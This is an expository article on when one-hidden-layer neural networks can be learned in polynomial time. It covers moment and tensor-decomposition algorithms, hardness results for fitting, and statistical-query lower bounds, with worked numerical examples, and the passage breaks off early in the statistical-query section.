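# When can neural networks be learned in polynomial time? Algorithms, hardness results and the gap between them

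## The learning problem and what counts as solving it

A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training a network means choosing the weights so that its outputs match a set of examples. This often works in practice. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies learning under limits on time and data, looks for conditions under which training provably works and conditions under which no fast method can work. Suppose that a network with unknown weights labeled the examples. The basic question is whether an algorithm can find a good approximation to that network in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

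The question has been only partly answered, even for networks with a single hidden layer. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) gives a fully polynomial-time algorithm for networks in which every neuron contributes with a positive weight and the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. It is not known whether such an algorithm exists when the weights can have either sign. Other results can seem contradictory, since some prove that training a three-neuron network is intractable while others prove that much larger networks are learnable. Most of the conflict disappears once the problem is stated exactly.

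### The network, the examples and the error

A one-hidden-layer network computes

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to k.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the k hidden neurons has a weight vector wᵢ, also of d numbers, and wᵢ·x is its inner product with x. The function σ is the activation, and the numbers aᵢ are the output coefficients. Some versions add a bias bᵢ inside the activation, σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), which moves the point at which the neuron switches on.

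The most common activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(t) = max(0, t). Multiplying wᵢ by a positive number multiplies the neuron's output by the same number, so we can move the length of each wᵢ into its coefficient aᵢ and assume that all the weight vectors have length 1.

The learner receives independent pairs (x, y), where x is drawn at random from some distribution and y = f(x). It cannot choose x. It then outputs a function h whose squared error, E[(h(x) − f(x))²], must be at most ε, where E is the average over fresh inputs. Because the examples are random, the learner may fail with some small probability. This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model that Leslie Valiant introduced. Conventions for ε differ a little. Diakonikolas and colleagues, for instance, require the square root of the error to be at most ε times the overall size of f, so that changing the units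 of the labels makes no difference.

Fully polynomial time means that one polynomial in d, k and 1/ε bounds both the running time and the number of examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues list earlier algorithms for positive ReLU networks that fall short of this in different ways. One has a running time that includes the factor (k/ε)^O(k²), which is polynomial for any fixed number of neurons k but grows faster than any polynomial in k. A later one, by Diakonikolas and Kane, takes time polynomial in d and k but exponential in a power of 1/ε, so it can learn wide networks efficiently only to low accuracy.

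### Four choices that change the answer

*Arbitrary or Gaussian inputs.* An algorithm for arbitrary inputs has to succeed whatever distribution generates x, including one that an adversary designed to conceal the network. Cryptographic constructions make even modest networks hard to learn in this setting. With Gaussian inputs, each of the d coordinates is an independent standard normal variable. This distribution is the same in every direction, so an adversary can't use it to conceal the network. Gaussian inputs are unusually favorable, and real data such as photographs and sentences are not Gaussian, so a theorem about Gaussian inputs doesn't transfer to real data without further argument.

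*Proper or improper output.* A proper learner must output a network of the target's own form. An improper learner may output any function that it can evaluate efficiently, as long as the predictions are good. Allowing improper output can make an intractable problem easy. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard example from Boolean logic. Take a rule of the form "T₁ or T₂ or T₃", where each term T is a conjunction of yes/no conditions on d variables. Pitt and Valiant showed that no polynomial-time algorithm learns such rules properly unless RP = NP, an equality that few complexity theorists expect. But the same rule can be written as a conjunction of clauses, each of which joins one condition from T₁, one from T₂ and one from T₃ with "or". There are only about (2d)³ possible clauses, so a learner can begin with all of them and strike out every clause that some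 positive example violates. Positive examples satisfy every clause of the true rule, so none of those are struck out, and the conjunction of the remaining clauses fits the data. This improper learner runs in polynomial time, but its larger set of possible outputs means it needs a larger sample, with a size that grows roughly as d³.

The recent algorithms for ReLU networks make only limited use of this freedom. Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm outputs a linear function plus at most k absolute-value terms, which is a small network outside the target class. In *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, Zheng (2026) obtains a positive ReLU network that may need up to k + min(k, d) neurons when the target has k.

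Recovering the weight vectors is a stronger goal than predicting well, and it is sometimes impossible. For example, suppose a network has three neurons, each with coefficient 1, whose weight vectors are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that they sum to zero. Reversing all three vectors gives a second network. Since σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, the outputs of the two networks differ by (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)·x, which is zero for every x. The networks have different weights but compute the same function, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

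Parameter recovery is also hard in more ordinary cases. Two neurons with nearly parallel weight vectors behave almost like one neuron, and telling them apart takes great precision that prediction does not require. A neuron with a tiny coefficient is also hard to find, but it matters little for prediction. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that dropping every neuron with a coefficient below √ε/k adds at most about ε to the squared error. Theorems on parameter recovery therefore assume that the weight vectors are well separated or linearly independent, while theorems on prediction can sometimes do without these assumptions.

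*Clean or noisy labels.* Labels are clean if y = f(x) exactly. A mild form of noise adds a random error whose average is zero at every x. In the harder agnostic setting, the labels need not fit any network, and the learner's error is compared with that of the best-fitting network. Zheng separates the effects of noise and misfit with an identity. Let g(x) be the average label at x. Then the expected squared error of any h against the labels equals the variance of the labels around g plus E[(g(x) − h(x))²]. No choice of h can reduce the variance term. If g is itself a positive network, Zheng's learner brings the other term down to ε despite the noise. Otherwise the guarantee is weaker, because the bound includes the squared distance from g to the nearest such network, multiplied by about k³, up to logarithms.

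### Why data is not the obstacle

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) separates three questions about a class of networks: how many examples learning takes, which functions the networks can express, and how much computation learning takes. It reports encouraging answers to the first two and identifies the third as the difficulty.

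A rough calculation with d = 100 inputs and k = 10 neurons shows why. If the output coefficients are fixed and each of the 1,000 hidden weights can take ten values, there are 10^1000 candidate networks. A standard bound covers any finite set of N candidates, given M examples and errors on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability 1 − δ, no candidate's true error exceeds its error on the sample by more than the square root of (ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2M). The bound depends on N only through ln N, which is about 2,300 here, so roughly 115,000 examples are enough to keep the excess to at most 0.1 for all the candidates at once, with 99 percent confidence. Allowing a hundred values per weight only doubles the number of examples needed.

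The learner could then try every candidate and keep the one that fits best. This method works well statistically, but it would take 10^1000 steps.

The argument does not depend on the grid. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) bounds the VC dimension of ReLU networks, which is the largest number of inputs to which the networks can assign every possible pattern of yes/no labels. The number of examples needed for learning grows in proportion to this quantity, or to its counterpart for real-valued outputs, the pseudodimension. For a network with W weights in L layers, both are at most of order W·L·log W. A one-hidden-layer network has about kd weights and two layers, so the bound is of order kd·log(kd). A polynomial number of examples is therefore enough, and the remaining question is how long it takes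 to learn from them.

### Why hardness of fitting does not settle the matter

The classic evidence that extraction is slow comes from Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. Their network has d binary inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron computes a threshold function, which outputs +1 if a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs exceeds some cutoff and −1 otherwise. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and cutoffs reproduce all the labels in a given list of examples. A polynomial-time method for this problem would therefore give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

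Blum and Rivest's proof turns the set-splitting puzzle into a data set. The puzzle is to divide a collection of items into two parts so that none of certain given groups of items falls entirely within one part. Blum and Rivest give each item its own input coordinate and label the all-zero input plus. For each item, they add an input with a 1 only in that item's coordinate, labeled minus. For each group, they add an input with 1s only in its members' coordinates, labeled plus.

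Their example has items 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The plus points are then 000, 110 and 011, and the minus points are 100, 010 and 001. Splitting the items into {1, 3} and {2} solves the puzzle and also gives weights for the network. One hidden neuron tests whether −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ exceeds −½, and of the six points only 100 and 001 fail. The other tests whether 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ exceeds −½, and only 010 fails. Every plus point passes both tests, so the output neuron only has to compute "and".

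Conversely, if a neuron separates all of a group's single-item points from the origin, it also separates their sum from the origin. That sum is the group's plus point, so the fit fails. Any weights that fit the data therefore solve the puzzle. Six more points in three extra dimensions rule out fits in which the output neuron computes something other than "and".

Later work, surveyed in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026), found the same difficulty for ReLU. Finding the best-fitting weights is NP-hard even for a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum, with no hidden neurons. For some fully connected networks with two inputs and two outputs, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution. Brand and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for networks of constant size in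 which each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron. Choosing the architecture is also hard, since finding the smallest number of hidden neurons is NP-hard in every fixed input dimension, even dimension one (*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, 2026).

These results do not show that learning from benign data is hard. Blum and Rivest chose their data points to encode an NP-hard problem. A Gaussian sample labeled by an actual network does not encode such a problem, so an algorithm that fails on their points may still do well on the sample.

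The results also concern a fixed architecture, and Blum and Rivest show how much that matters. They prove that fitting a variant whose output neuron computes "exactly one of the two hidden neurons is active" is also NP-complete if inputs may take three values. Yet a single threshold neuron can classify any data set that the variant can, provided that its inputs include all products of pairs of the original inputs. Linear programming trains that neuron in polynomial time, so an improper learner can avoid the hardness of fitting the variant.

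Standard reductions probably cannot show that improper learning is hard assuming only P ≠ NP. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, show that a broad family of these reductions could succeed only if the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, collapsed, which few researchers believe happens.

*From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) explains why the usual hardness argument fails for improper learners. That argument shows that it is hard to distinguish data sets that some function in the class fits from data sets that no function in the class fits. An improper learner may fit both kinds, because it can use functions outside the class, so its success doesn't reveal which kind it was given. The paper instead compares fittable data with randomly labelled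 data. No learner can predict random labels on new examples better than chance, so if a learner does predict well, the labels have structure. Hardness for improper learners then follows from the assumption that random instances of some problem are hard, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Evidence against fast learning of networks therefore tends to rest on average-case or cryptographic assumptions, or to cover only a restricted class of algorithms.

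### What Gaussian inputs make visible

Gaussian inputs help because certain averages over the examples reveal the weight vectors. These averages use the Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution.

Let t be a standard normal variable, so that the averages of t², t⁴ and t⁶ are 1, 3 and 15, and all odd powers average to zero. Start from the powers 1, t, t², t³ and so on, and subtract from each whatever overlaps with the earlier ones, where the overlap of two functions is the average of their product. The constant 1 and t already have zero overlap. The power t² has average 1, so subtract 1. The power t³ overlaps with t by 3, so subtract 3t. Continuing in this way gives the Hermite polynomials:

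He₀ = 1, He₁ = t, He₂ = t² − 1, He₃ = t³ − 3t, He₄ = t⁴ − 6t² + 3.

By construction the average of He_m(t)·He_n(t) is zero whenever m and n differ. In particular, every Hermite polynomial after He₀ averages to zero.

For an input x with d coordinates, the counterpart of the one-variable Hermite polynomial He_m is the Hermite tensor He_m(x), an array of numbers with m indices (a vector has one index, a matrix two). If coordinate 1 occurs m₁ times in an entry's list of indices, coordinate 2 occurs m₂ times, and so on, the entry is He_m₁(x₁)·He_m₂(x₂)⋯. For m = 2 the tensor is the matrix xxᵀ − I, with xⱼ² − 1 on the diagonal and xᵢxⱼ off it.

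It also matters that the tensor He_m(x) rotates with x. A formula that Diakonikolas and colleagues use shows this. Up to their normalisation, He_m(x) is the average of the m-th tensor power of x + iz, where z is an independent Gaussian vector and i is the imaginary unit. Rotating z does not change its distribution, so rotating x rotates the average in the same way.

Now take a single neuron σ(w·x) with w of length 1, and choose coordinates so that w points along the first axis. The neuron's output is then σ(x₁). Consider the average of σ(x₁) times an entry of He_m(x). If the entry involves any coordinate other than the first, the average contains a factor E[He_n(xⱼ)] with n ≥ 1, and that factor is zero. Only the entry with all indices equal to 1 survives, and its value is

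c_m = E[σ(t)·He_m(t)].

A tensor whose only nonzero entry is c_m in that position is c_m·w^⊗m, where w^⊗m is the tensor power of w, the array of all products of m of its coordinates. Rotating back to the original coordinates leaves this expression unchanged. Adding up the neurons gives the moment identity:

E[y·He_m(x)] = c_m Σ aᵢ wᵢ^⊗m.

A learner can estimate the left side by averaging over examples, and the right side is a weighted sum of powers of the unknown vectors. Label noise with zero mean at every x does not change the expected value of the average.

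How much we can learn from the identity depends on the constants c_m. For the ReLU, computing them requires only the averages of t, t³ and t⁵ over positive t, which are 1/√(2π), 2/√(2π) and 8/√(2π).

- Order 2: σ(t)·He₂(t) equals t³ − t for positive t, so c₂ = (2 − 1)/√(2π) = 1/√(2π), about 0.399.
- Order 3: c₃ = 0.
- Order 4: σ(t)·He₄(t) equals t⁵ − 6t³ + 3t for positive t, so c₄ = (8 − 12 + 3)/√(2π) = −1/√(2π), about −0.399.

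The coefficient at order 3 is zero, as is every later odd-order coefficient, because the ReLU is the sum σ(t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The first term is orthogonal to every Hermite polynomial beyond He₁. The second is symmetric about zero, while Hermite polynomials of odd order are antisymmetric, so their products average to zero. For the even orders 2j, Zheng derives c₂ⱼ = (−1)^(j−1)·(2j−3)!!/√(2π), where the double factorial (2j−3)!! is the product 1·3·5⋯(2j−3) and equals 1 when j = 1.

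So the first moment gives only the vector ½Σ aᵢwᵢ, and everything else has to come from even orders. Even powers of w and −w are equal, so they don't determine the sign of w. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore subtract the linear function given by the first moment, which leaves ½Σ aᵢ|wᵢ·x|, where the sign of wᵢ no longer matters. The second moment is a matrix that in general determines the span of the weight vectors but not the individual vectors. The next nonzero moment has order 4 and is a tensor with d⁴ entries, or a hundred million for d = 100. Tensor decomposition algorithms are designed to recover the vectors from such a tensor.

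The signs of the aᵢ also matter because positive terms in an even moment add up, while terms of mixed sign can cancel. Cancellation can leave very little information for a learner that relies on these moments. This limits that kind of algorithm but not others, and the same caution about which algorithms are covered applies to each type of evidence about learnability.

| Type of evidence | Algorithms that it constrains |
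|---|---|
| Algorithm with a proof | None; it establishes that learning is feasible under its stated conditions |
| NP-hardness of fitting | Polynomial-time methods that must find optimal weights for a given architecture on every data set, if P ≠ NP |
| Correlational statistical query (CSQ) lower bound | Learners whose only information about the labels is approximate averages of the label times a function of the input |
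| Statistical query (SQ) lower bound | Learners that receive approximate averages of any function of input and label, and never single examples |
| Reduction from random tensor decomposition | All polynomial-time algorithms for the stated learning task, if random instances of the tensor problem are hard |
| Reduction from cryptography | All polynomial-time algorithms for the stated learning task, improper ones included, if the cryptographic assumption holds |
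| Experiment | Only the training procedures and settings that the experimenters ran |

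## Algorithms that read the weights from low-order moments

The method of moments is the usual way to get the weight vectors from the moment identity. The learner estimates a low-order moment tensor, decomposes it to get the weight vectors, and then fits the output coefficients. The last step is easy because, once the vectors are known, the output is a linear function of the k numbers σ(wᵢ·x), so least squares gives the coefficients. Most of the conditions in the theorems come from the decomposition.

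### Why a matrix is not enough

Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons with coefficient 1 and weight vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Apart from the constant c₂, its second moment is the matrix w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The eigenvectors of this matrix are (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues are always perpendicular, and w₁ and w₂ are not, so the eigenvectors can't be w₁ and w₂. A second network, with these eigenvectors as its weight vectors and coefficients 1.6 and 0.4, has the same second moment, so this matrix can't be used to tell the two networks apart.

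For bias-free ReLU networks the next nonzero moment has order 4. One way to use it, which Diakonikolas and colleagues also build on at higher orders, is to contract the tensor with a chosen vector u along all but two of its indices. Up to the constant c₄, the result is the matrix

M_u = Σ aᵢ (wᵢ·u)² wᵢwᵢᵀ.

The learner never has to write down the full tensor. For u of length 1 it can average y times the matrix

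((u·x)² − 1)(xxᵀ − I) − 2(u·x)(xuᵀ + uxᵀ) + 2uuᵀ,

which is the contraction of He₄(x), and divide by c₄. With d = 100 this matrix has only 10,000 entries.

### Comparing two contractions

Two choices of u give two sums of the same matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ with different weights, and the comparison gives the vectors away. Let W be the matrix with columns w₁, …, w_k, and let D_u be the diagonal matrix with entries aᵢ(wᵢ·u)². Then M_u = W D_u Wᵀ. If k = d and W is invertible, a second vector v gives

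M_v M_u⁻¹ = W D_v D_u⁻¹ W⁻¹.

So the eigenvectors of M_v M_u⁻¹ are the weight vectors, and the eigenvalues are (wᵢ·v)²/(wᵢ·u)². The output coefficients cancel, whatever their signs. If no two weight vectors are parallel, the eigenvalues all differ for random u and v. When there are fewer neurons than inputs, the same calculation works inside the span of the weight vectors.

This is simultaneous diagonalisation, usually credited to Robert Jennrich and to a 1970 paper by Richard Harshman. In the example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) give

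- M_u with rows (1.1296, 0.1728) and (0.1728, 0.2304)
- M_v with rows (0.2304, 0.3072) and (0.3072, 0.4096)
- M_v M_u⁻¹ with rows (0, 4/3) and (0, 16/9).

The last matrix sends (1, 0) to zero and multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 16/9. Its eigenvectors are therefore w₁ and w₂, with eigenvalues 0 and 16/9.

The calculation needs linearly independent weight vectors, because otherwise W has no inverse, even when restricted to their span. If we add a third neuron with w₃ = (0, 1) and coefficient 1, the three true directions lie at 0, 53.1 and 90 degrees. But the 2 × 2 matrix has only two eigenvector directions, at about 6.6 and 78.5 degrees, and neither matches a weight vector.

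Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, state the condition for a general third-order tensor Σ pᵢ⊗qᵢ⊗rᵢ. The pᵢ must be linearly independent, as must the qᵢ, and no two rᵢ may be parallel. A fourth moment fits this form if we set pᵢ = qᵢ = wᵢ and treat wᵢ⊗wᵢ as one long vector rᵢ. They also quote a version that tolerates errors in the tensor below a bound that shrinks polynomially as the vectors approach dependence.

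### How the estimate loses stability

A learner has only estimates of M_u and M_v. Let w₂ = (cos θ, sin θ), so that θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. Then M_v M_u⁻¹ has rows (0, tan θ) and (0, tan² θ), and its eigenvalues are 0 and tan² θ. As θ shrinks, the eigenvalues approach each other and M_u becomes nearly singular, so its inverse magnifies any error in the estimates.

Suppose that everything is exact except the lower right entry of M_v, which is slightly too large. The estimated directions come out as follows.

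| True directions | Error in the entry | Estimated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 53.1° | 0.01 | 0.2° and 53.8° |
| 0° and 5.7° | 0.01 | 2.8° and 87.1° |
| 0° and 5.7° | 0.0001 | 2.2° and 14.7° |
| 0° and 5.7° | 0.000001 | 0.1° and 5.8° |

An error that hardly matters when the two neurons are 53 degrees apart ruins the answer when they are 5.7 degrees apart (θ = 0.1 radians). Instead of the neurons' directions, the learner finds one direction midway between them and another almost perpendicular to both. With this u and v, the tolerable error shrinks roughly as θ⁴. An average over M examples has an error of order 1/√M, so an accuracy of 0.000001 requires about 10¹² examples. Better choices of u and v lower the exponent but don't remove the dependence on θ.

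Theorems usually express this through the condition number κ of W, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. κ is 2 for the first pair of vectors and about 20 for the second. Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018), in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, prove that κ is at least a constant divided by the smallest angle between two weight vectors. But κ can also be huge when the angles are all large, for example when three weight vectors lie almost in one plane. A bound that is polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and κ is not fully polynomial, because the definition of the network puts no limit on κ.

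### Inputs with a known density

Gaussian inputs enter the method only through the Hermite polynomials. Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, replace these with functions that suit the density p(x) of whatever inputs the learner has. The score function of order m is

S_m(x) = (−1)^m ∇^m p(x) / p(x),

where ∇^m p is the tensor of all m-th partial derivatives. For the standard normal density, S_m is the Hermite tensor He_m. For other smooth densities, integration by parts moves the derivatives from p onto f and gives E[y·S₃(x)] = E[∇³f(x)], if the boundary terms vanish. Since f depends on x only through the products wᵢ·x, each derivative brings out another factor wᵢ. The third moment is again a weighted sum of the tensors wᵢ^⊗3.

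Their algorithm decomposes this tensor by power iteration. It first changes coordinates to make the components perpendicular, then repeatedly contracts the tensor with a vector u along two indices and replaces u with the normalised result. It estimates the biases from the phases of certain Fourier averages and fits the output layer by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. For Gaussian inputs and a squared error of ε, the leading terms of the bound give about (kd³/ε) × (s_max²/s_min⁶) examples, where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of W. The second factor is 25 for two vectors 53.1 degrees apart and about 16 million for two vectors 5.7 degrees apart.

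The theorem doesn't cover ReLU. It assumes σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), which holds for the sigmoid and the step function but not for ReLU. This symmetry is needed because the decomposition can return −wᵢ instead of wᵢ, and the symmetry lets the output layer compensate for the wrong sign. The theorem also requires every neuron's average third derivative to be nonzero, and it is zero for a ReLU without bias. Finally, the inputs must have a continuous density, which rules out binary inputs. Janzamin and colleagues point out that with binary inputs the problem would include learning parity with noise, a standard hard problem.

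The learner must also know p, at least up to a constant factor. This is realistic if an experimenter chooses the input distribution, as in a survey or a drug trial. Otherwise the learner has to estimate p, which is hard in general but manageable for Gaussian inputs with an unknown covariance. Bakshi and colleagues estimate the covariance and transform the inputs, and the resources this requires depend on how unequal the variances are.

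Assuming the wrong shape for the input distribution is worse. Suppose each coordinate is uniform with mean 0 and variance 1, but the learner uses Hermite polynomials. The fourth moment of a coordinate is then 1.8, so He₄ averages 1.8 − 6 + 3 = −1.2 instead of 0. Along a coordinate that the network ignores, the estimated fourth Hermite moment is −1.2 times the average label. With ten neurons of coefficient 1 whose weights spread over many coordinates, the average label is about 4 and this spurious entry is about −4.8, whereas a real neuron contributes −0.4 along its own direction.

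### From rough estimates to precise ones

Estimating weights precisely from moments takes many examples, because halving the error requires four times as many. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, use moments only to find a starting point for gradient descent. For the ReLU, they contract the fourth moment once with a random vector, which leaves a third-order tensor. They also use the second moment to find the span of the weight vectors, then estimate and decompose the tensor only inside that span, which reduces the number of examples needed from cubic to linear in d. With d = 100 and k = 10, the tensor has 1,000 entries inside the span, compared with a million in full.

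Gradient descent on the squared error then refines the initial estimate of the weights. Zhong and colleagues show that near the true weights the loss curves upward in every direction, so each step shrinks the distance to them by a constant factor, at least for smooth activations. The total number of examples grows only logarithmically with the required precision. The result requires Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, at most d neurons and linearly independent weight vectors, and the proof also uses fresh examples at every step.

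The bound depends on κ and on a second condition number, λ, which is the product of all k singular values of W, each divided by the smallest. If one singular value is 1 and the others are all 2, κ is 2 but λ is 2^(k−1), or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ for 50 neurons. The bound can therefore be exponential in k even when most people would call W well conditioned.

The convergence proof also covers the squared ReLU but not the ReLU, which has a corner at zero. *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (2018) proves that gradient descent from a tensor start works for the ReLU too, up to a statistical error, even with noisy labels. The start seems to matter in practice as well. In a test by Zhong and colleagues with 10 inputs, 5 squared-ReLU neurons and 10,000 examples, gradient descent converged fastest from the tensor start and did not converge when both layers started at random.

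When the labels are noiseless, Bakshi and colleagues can recover the weights of networks with several outputs exactly. Their method uses the fact that a ReLU is zero on half of all Gaussian inputs. From a good enough estimate of the weights, the learner can tell which neurons are off on each of a limited set of examples. For each neuron, it then looks for a linear combination of the outputs that is zero wherever that neuron is off. They prove that, with high probability, the only such combinations are multiples of the neuron's own activity. The learner finds one by solving linear equations, then computes the weights from it in the same way. The running time is polynomial in the dimensions and the condition numbers of both layers, and does not depend on ε. With random label noise, they recover the weights only approximately, and the running time bound depends on 1/ε.

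The algorithm makes the strong assumption that the matrix of output coefficients has rank k, so the network needs at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, and a single-output network can have only one hidden neuron. A second algorithm by Bakshi and colleagues handles networks with fewer outputs, but its running time contains κ^O(k), and it requires that no neuron's column of output coefficients be a non-negative multiple of another's. With a single output, that allows at most two hidden neurons, one with a positive coefficient and one with a negative one.

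Gradient descent can also do the whole job without a tensor start, if it minimises a different loss. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, first show what the ordinary squared error measures. If the learner's network has unit weight vectors zⱼ and coefficients αⱼ, its squared error on clean Gaussian data is

Σ_m (c_m²/m!) · ‖Σ aᵢwᵢ^⊗m − Σ αⱼzⱼ^⊗m‖²,

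where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Minimising it amounts to decomposing the moment tensors of every order at once. That sounds promising, but in their simulations gradient descent got stuck when the learner's network had the same number of neurons as the target, even with fresh examples throughout.

Ge and colleagues therefore design a loss from the fourth moment alone. With constant factors absorbed into μ and ν, it is

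Σᵢ aᵢ Σ_{j≠l} (wᵢ·zⱼ)²(wᵢ·z_l)² − μ Σᵢⱼ aᵢ(wᵢ·zⱼ)⁴ + ν Σⱼ (|zⱼ|² − 1)².

The first term penalises two learned vectors that overlap with the same true vector. By itself it can have bad local minima when the largest aᵢ is more than twice the smallest, so the second term pulls each learned vector towards some true vector. The third term keeps the learned vectors' lengths near 1. Although the wᵢ are unknown, the learner can estimate the first two terms by averaging the label times a polynomial of degree 4 in x.

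For orthogonal weight vectors, they prove that every local minimum of this loss gives the true vectors, up to order, sign and a slight change of length. Stochastic gradient descent finds such a minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, and a change of coordinates extends the result to any linearly independent weights. All the aᵢ must be positive, since a negative aᵢ would make overlap lower the loss, and the analysis treats the ratio of the largest aᵢ to the smallest as a constant.

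### Biases and coefficients of either sign

A bias changes how visible a neuron is in each moment. For neurons σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and m ≥ 2, Awasthi and colleagues derive

E[y·He_m(x)] = Σ (−1)^m aᵢ · He_{m−2}(bᵢ) · exp(−bᵢ²/2)/√(2π) · wᵢ^⊗m.

At order 4 the factor is He₂(bᵢ) = bᵢ² − 1, so a neuron with bias 1 or −1 contributes nothing to the fourth moment. At order 3 the factor is He₁(bᵢ) = bᵢ, which is zero only when the neuron has no bias. Two consecutive Hermite polynomials are never zero at the same point, so the learner can avoid missing any neuron by decomposing both the third and fourth moments, pooling the vectors and discarding duplicates.

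The remaining parameters follow from small linear systems. If p and q are the multiples of wᵢ^⊗2 and wᵢ^⊗3 in the second and third moments, then bᵢ = −q/p and aᵢ = p·√(2π)·exp(bᵢ²/2). The signs of the weight vectors come from the first moment, Σ aᵢΦ(bᵢ)wᵢ. Since Φ(bᵢ), the probability that neuron i is on, is positive, the coefficient of wᵢ has the same sign as aᵢ. If the learner has −wᵢ instead, it gets a coefficient of the opposite sign when it expands the first moment in its estimated vectors.

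A neuron with a very large positive bias is on for every input in the sample, so it acts like a linear function there. If there are several such neurons, the data determine only their sum. A neuron with a very large negative bias is practically never on. Awasthi and colleagues replace all of these neurons with a single linear function. Their output network has at most k + 2 hidden neurons and predicts well, but it doesn't recover every weight.

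The coefficients aᵢ can have either sign here, as long as none is too close to zero. This bears on the open problem of mixed signs, because it shows that mixed signs alone don't make the method fail. Terms of opposite sign in a moment can cancel only if the tensor powers of the weight vectors are linearly dependent, or nearly so, and the theorem's condition on the weights rules that out.

### Where the guarantees stop

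Requiring the weight vectors to be linearly independent limits the network to k ≤ d neurons. Higher moments relax this limit, because the tensor powers wᵢ^⊗ℓ can be independent even when the vectors are not. Janzamin and colleagues use this to allow about d² neurons or more, and Awasthi and colleagues prove a version for ReLUs that uses moments up to order 2ℓ + 2. If the weight vectors have been given small random perturbations, the ReLU version handles k up to 0.99 times the number of distinct entries in a symmetric tensor of order ℓ. With d = 100 and ℓ = 2, that is 4,999 neurons, but the algorithm then uses the sixth moment, which has 10¹² entries. When ℓ > 1, the learner recovers weight vectors only up to sign, which is sometimes unavoidable.

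For any fixed ℓ, the running time is polynomial. But no fixed ℓ covers every k that is polynomial in d, and decomposing even random tensors of a fixed order seems to become intractable when they have too many components.

Bakshi and colleagues show that some dependence on the condition number κ is unavoidable, since the number of examples and the time needed to recover the weights both grow at least linearly with κ. Nearly parallel neurons are hard to recover because few inputs distinguish them. When the angle between two neurons' weight vectors is 0.1 radians, one neuron is on and the other off for only about 3 percent of Gaussian inputs. On the rest, either both are off or the label depends only on the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂, which does not determine the two vectors.

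Prediction does not require separating the two. Replacing those neurons, each with coefficient 1, by a single neuron halfway between them with coefficient 2 gives a squared error of about 0.00006, while the average squared output is about 2. A learner that only has to predict can therefore sometimes do without the condition on the weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm needs no such condition when the output coefficients are positive and the neurons have no biases.

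## Lower bounds for learners that see only averages

Moment methods and gradient descent both average functions of the examples and compute with the averages. This makes it possible to prove, without assuming P ≠ NP or anything else unproved, that a whole class of learners fails. The proofs bound how much information the learner can get from the averages, so they hold no matter how much computation it does between one average and the next.

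### Queries and tolerance

In the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced, the learner receives estimates of averages instead of individual examples. It chooses a tolerance τ > 0 and a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns some number within τ of the average E[φ(x, y)]. Each query can depend on earlier answers. A correlational (CSQ) learner may only choose functions of the form y·q(x), so it learns about the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input.

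The tolerance stands in for sampling error. Simulating a query of tolerance τ takes about 1/τ² examples, as *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) notes, so a tolerance of 0.001 requires about a million. The lower bounds rely on the oracle being free to return the least helpful number within the tolerance, whereas sampling error is random.

Gradient descent on the squared loss fits the correlational model. Suppose the learner trains a network h_θ with weights θ. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, write the gradient as

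∇E[(h_θ(x) − y)²] = 2E[h_θ(x)·∇h_θ(x)] − 2E[y·∇h_θ(x)].

The first term contains no labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it without queries. Each coordinate of the second term is a correlational query. For example, if h_θ contains a ReLU neuron with weight vector z and coefficient b, the query for the weight zⱼ averages y times a function that equals b·xⱼ where z·x > 0 and zero elsewhere. This holds for any architecture of h_θ, so the lower bounds also apply to gradient descent on a network far larger than the target.

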